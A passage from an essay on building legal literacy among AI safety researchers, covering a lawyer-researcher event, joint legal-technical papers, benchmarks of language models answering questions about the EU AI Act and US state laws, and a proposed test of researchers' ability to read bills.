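On 25 and 26 October 2025, the group AI-Plans held an event in London and online to pair lawyers with technical AI safety researchers. The organisers had expected mostly law students, but according to their announcement, *AI Safety Law-a-thon*, more than 45 lawyers signed up in the first two days, including senior ones from large firms. The organisers still needed at least 40 technical researchers, even though researchers could attend free. One organiser asked people who had liked the announcement why they hadn't registered.

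The event page for AI-Plans' *AI Safety Law-a-Thon* lists 140 attendees. It doesn't give separate numbers for lawyers and researchers, so it is unclear whether the organisers filled the technical places.

The page describes three tasks. In the first, teams had to decide who should pay when a product built on another company's model discriminates against people. In the second, they prepared a technical risk assessment for a claim against the company that made the original model. The third was about a test courts might use to assign blame, in which the court blames whoever did the fine-tuning if a harm appears in the fine-tuned model but not in the original.

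The third task shows why lawyers might need a technical partner. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to assess loan applications, and the model starts rejecting people with foreign names. An expert tests the original model, finds no bias and blames the company. But the original developer's safety training may have hidden a bias that almost any further training would bring back. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning a different developer's model on the same data. If that model shows the same bias, the company's data is a more likely cause, but if it shows none, the data is probably not the whole explanation.

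However, the page told teams what to conclude. They had to show why the court's shortcut fails and how AI companies' disclaimers conflict with EU liability law. This is good training for advocates but a poor way to find out whether a legal claim is true. The page also says that some contract terms written by large technology companies "just do not hold under EU law". That is too broad. The EU's Product Liability Directive stops a company from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but it generally leaves two businesses free to agree on how to share the cost, subject to national contract law.

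Before the event, a reader with a legal background asked why busy professionals would give up a weekend for it and how participants would prepare. The organiser replied that confirmed participants received preparatory materials. The event's results would have been a better answer, but neither the event page nor Hernandez's list of forum posts includes the teams' work, the judges' assessments or a survey of participants. The event shows that lawyers will volunteer for this kind of work, but outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers or the researchers learned anything.

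AI-Plans has also run the *AI and Liability Ideathon*, a brainstorming event for lawyers, engineers and students. Organisers of small events can publish the results, as AI Safety México did when it listed projects from its hackathon and described how little experience the participants had beforehand. One project tried to reduce false legal claims by language models in countries with civil-law systems.

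### Joint scholarship

Lawyers and technical researchers who write a paper together have to agree on every sentence, which takes time but leaves a public result. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) has seventeen authors, including law professors, computer scientists and philosophers. Two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, were also vice-chairs for the EU code of practice, whose chairs came from a similar mix of fields.

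The paper argues that alignment research has "generally overlooked" law and proposes three ways to use it. Developers could train AI systems to follow legal rules. They could borrow methods that judges use to interpret unclear texts, since companies also give their models written principles that don't cover every case. They could also borrow legal structures, such as the rules on when an agent must go back to its principal for instructions.

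Kolt and colleagues' claim that alignment researchers neglect law is plausible for commercial chatbots, which developers train mainly on company-written policies and users' preferences. But they don't support it with a count of papers, and they cite proposals to combine law and alignment from as early as 2016. The claim is also about what alignment researchers study, so it isn't evidence of how well they can read a bill.

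The most useful part of the paper for a technical reader is its list of choices that the phrase "follow the law" leaves open. Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to obey copyright law while building a website. Someone has to decide whether to apply the law where the user lives, where the developer is based or where the servers are. They also have to decide whether the agent should read the law literally or according to its purpose, and how certain it must be before acting. An engineer could easily write "comply with applicable law" in a specification without noticing these choices.

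Groups that mix disciplines find this work difficult. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) reports interviews about the regulation of AI in the public sector. Interviewees who knew both legal and design research saw value in combining them, but one called the process "painful". The paper concludes that the fields need better ways to develop a shared vocabulary.

Researchers who want both kinds of criticism can submit to the Symposium on Computer Science and Law, whose organisers, according to *SoK* (2025), want papers that combine rigorous computer science with rigorous legal analysis. But joint authorship doesn't catch every mistake. Alice Xiang has a law degree and Deborah Raji is a computer scientist, and their paper on fairness definitions still contained the sentence that reversed a burden of proof.

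### Language models as legal aids

Language models have become good at answering questions about a statute. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 110 open-ended questions about the EU AI Act. Each question had up to five criteria, and an answer was fully correct only if it met them all. In a harder version, each question followed a long conversation. After the system answered, the user warned that the answer might contain errors, and the researchers scored the system's second answer.

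| System | Fully correct | Fully correct in the harder version | Exact references found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI (specialist product) | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| gpt-5.5 with retrieved excerpts | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| gpt-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Pharos Labs (specialist product) | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| A search-based model from early 2025 | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% |
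| A university lab's system | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% |

The reference scores in the last column are from the standard version. The specialist products answered no more fully than a general model, but they were better at citing the exact paragraph. Warning the systems about errors was not a reliable check. It seems to have helped the older model, but gpt-5.5 with web search did worse in the harder version. Developers have since released newer models, so current systems may well do better.

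The answer key also has problems. Systems most often failed a question about whether an AI system is high-risk if it only organises information for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The key's answer was a clear "no", and the judge failed answers that began "not necessarily". But "not necessarily" is the better answer, because under Article 6(3) an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it performs only a narrow task. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the failures on this question may partly reflect the question writer's preference.

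Another criterion required a provider that discovers a risk to investigate and immediately take corrective action. One product answered that the provider must take corrective action only if the system breaks the Act's rules. Article 20 supports that answer, since it requires an investigation when there is a risk and corrective action when there is a breach. A human reviewer agreed with the AI judge on all 50 of the decisions sampled, but this only shows that the judge correctly applied the answer key written by Regenold, the consultancy that ran the test.

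The test used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026. In July the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so some answers that earned full marks, such as those about the August 2026 deadline, would now mislead a company. A researcher should therefore ask a model which version of a law it is using, then check the date on the official text.

Models do worse when they have to search many laws at once. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US states' unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's AI survey tool answered 58 percent correctly and Lexis+ AI 64 percent. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50 percent. STARA, a tool that some of the same researchers had helped develop, scored 83 percent.

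Many of the mistakes came from confusing related rules. When asked whether a state could deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, Westlaw's tool cited laws that allowed deductions for child support, and STARA wrongly counted a Michigan law about sharing information as one that allowed deductions. Lexis+ AI gave different answers to 12 of 24 questions depending on whether the researchers asked about three states or all fifty.

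The answers were scored against a survey that government attorneys had spent six months compiling, and the attorneys had made mistakes too. Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent errors and found 135 legal provisions that the attorneys had missed. Correcting for these raised STARA's score to 92 percent. The researchers did not similarly correct the commercial tools' scores, so 92 percent is not comparable with their 58 and 64 percent. In a smaller check of three questions, 5 of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw's tool turned out to be correct.

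These tests measure reading, but drafting is harder to score because a clause has no single correct wording. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) describes models as impressive at producing private legal documents but still limited at drafting law. Models can still help check a draft. A researcher could ask a model to look for overlapping definitions, like the two in SB 1047's June text, and then confirm the answer by reading the definitions.

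Someone who uses a model to read a bill should ask it to quote the relevant definition and every exception, then find those words in the official text. Afane and colleagues report that AI tools have invented citations or statutes in more than four hundred court cases. Some questions still need a lawyer:

- Could the researcher personally face a lawsuit or prosecution, for example for testing a company's model after it banned her account? What she types into a chatbot may not have the confidentiality of a conversation with a lawyer.
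- Do the words have a meaning in case law that the bill doesn't state, as "materially enabled" might?
- Would a proposed clause survive an opponent's attempt to avoid it, and does it conflict with a law the researcher hasn't read?
- Does helping a legislator count as lobbying under the tax rules for the researcher's employer?

The researcher should bring the lawyer the whole section and its definitions rather than just one phrase. That would probably have helped Gao more than a second opinion about "materially contribute".

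### Testing legal knowledge

There appears to be no published test of how well AI researchers understand law. LawAI reports job placements and satisfaction, and AI-Plans gives an attendance figure, but neither has published a before-and-after measure of participants' knowledge. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students on, among other things, how often they checked AI-generated work. Such surveys record what people say they do; they don't test whether people can read a statute correctly.

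A test would not be difficult to run. Researchers would receive a dated bill and an hour to answer twenty questions about it, with the text in front of them. Some questions would have a clear answer, some would concern ambiguous wording, and some would ask for a forecast that the text could not settle. Questions on the final version of SB 1047 might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Mistake it would reveal |
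|---|---|---|
| A developer skips a required test and nobody is hurt. Can the Attorney General sue? | Yes, for an injunction. A penalty needs harm or an imminent threat. | Assuming the state must wait for a catastrophe |
| Can a court fine an auditor who knowingly lies in a report? | Yes | Trusting an explainer's list of who has duties |
| A model made an attack cheaper, but the attacker could have managed without it. Did it "materially enable" the harm? | Unclear, with arguments on both sides | Treating ambiguous wording as settled |
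| Will companies stop releasing open models? | The text can't settle this | Treating a forecast as a legal requirement |

Three lawyers would first answer the questions separately. If they all gave the same answer and cited the same words, that answer would go into the key. If they disagreed, the organisers would look at their reasons and might reclassify the question as ambiguous. Legal experts disagree often enough to make this step necessary. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), three people with legal training rated each of 120 fictional documents for compliance with the AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.651, where 1 is perfect. One document about credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5.

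The same test could compare the remedies. The organisers would randomly assign researchers to four groups. One would have only the bill, and each of the others would also have one aid: an explainer, a language model or half an hour with a lawyer. Everyone would take a similar test on another bill beforehand, and again six months later because Collins and Evans suspect that fluency fades. Participants would also say how confident they were in each answer, because an explainer might raise confidence more than accuracy.

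The number of people needed depends on the size of the improvement the organisers want to detect. For a comparison of two groups, a standard estimate is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, σ is the typical spread of scores and δ is the improvement the organisers want to detect. The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level. If scores typically vary by 15 points and the organisers want to detect an improvement of 10, they need 36 people in each group, or 144 in total. AI-Plans listed almost that many people at the Law-a-Thon, but that count included the lawyers.

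A second part of the test would cover drafting. Each participant would write a short definition, such as one for a model built on another company's model. Lawyers who didn't know who had written it would then have an hour to find a case it wrongly included or left out. At least two lawyers should examine each definition separately, because one may miss a loophole the other finds.
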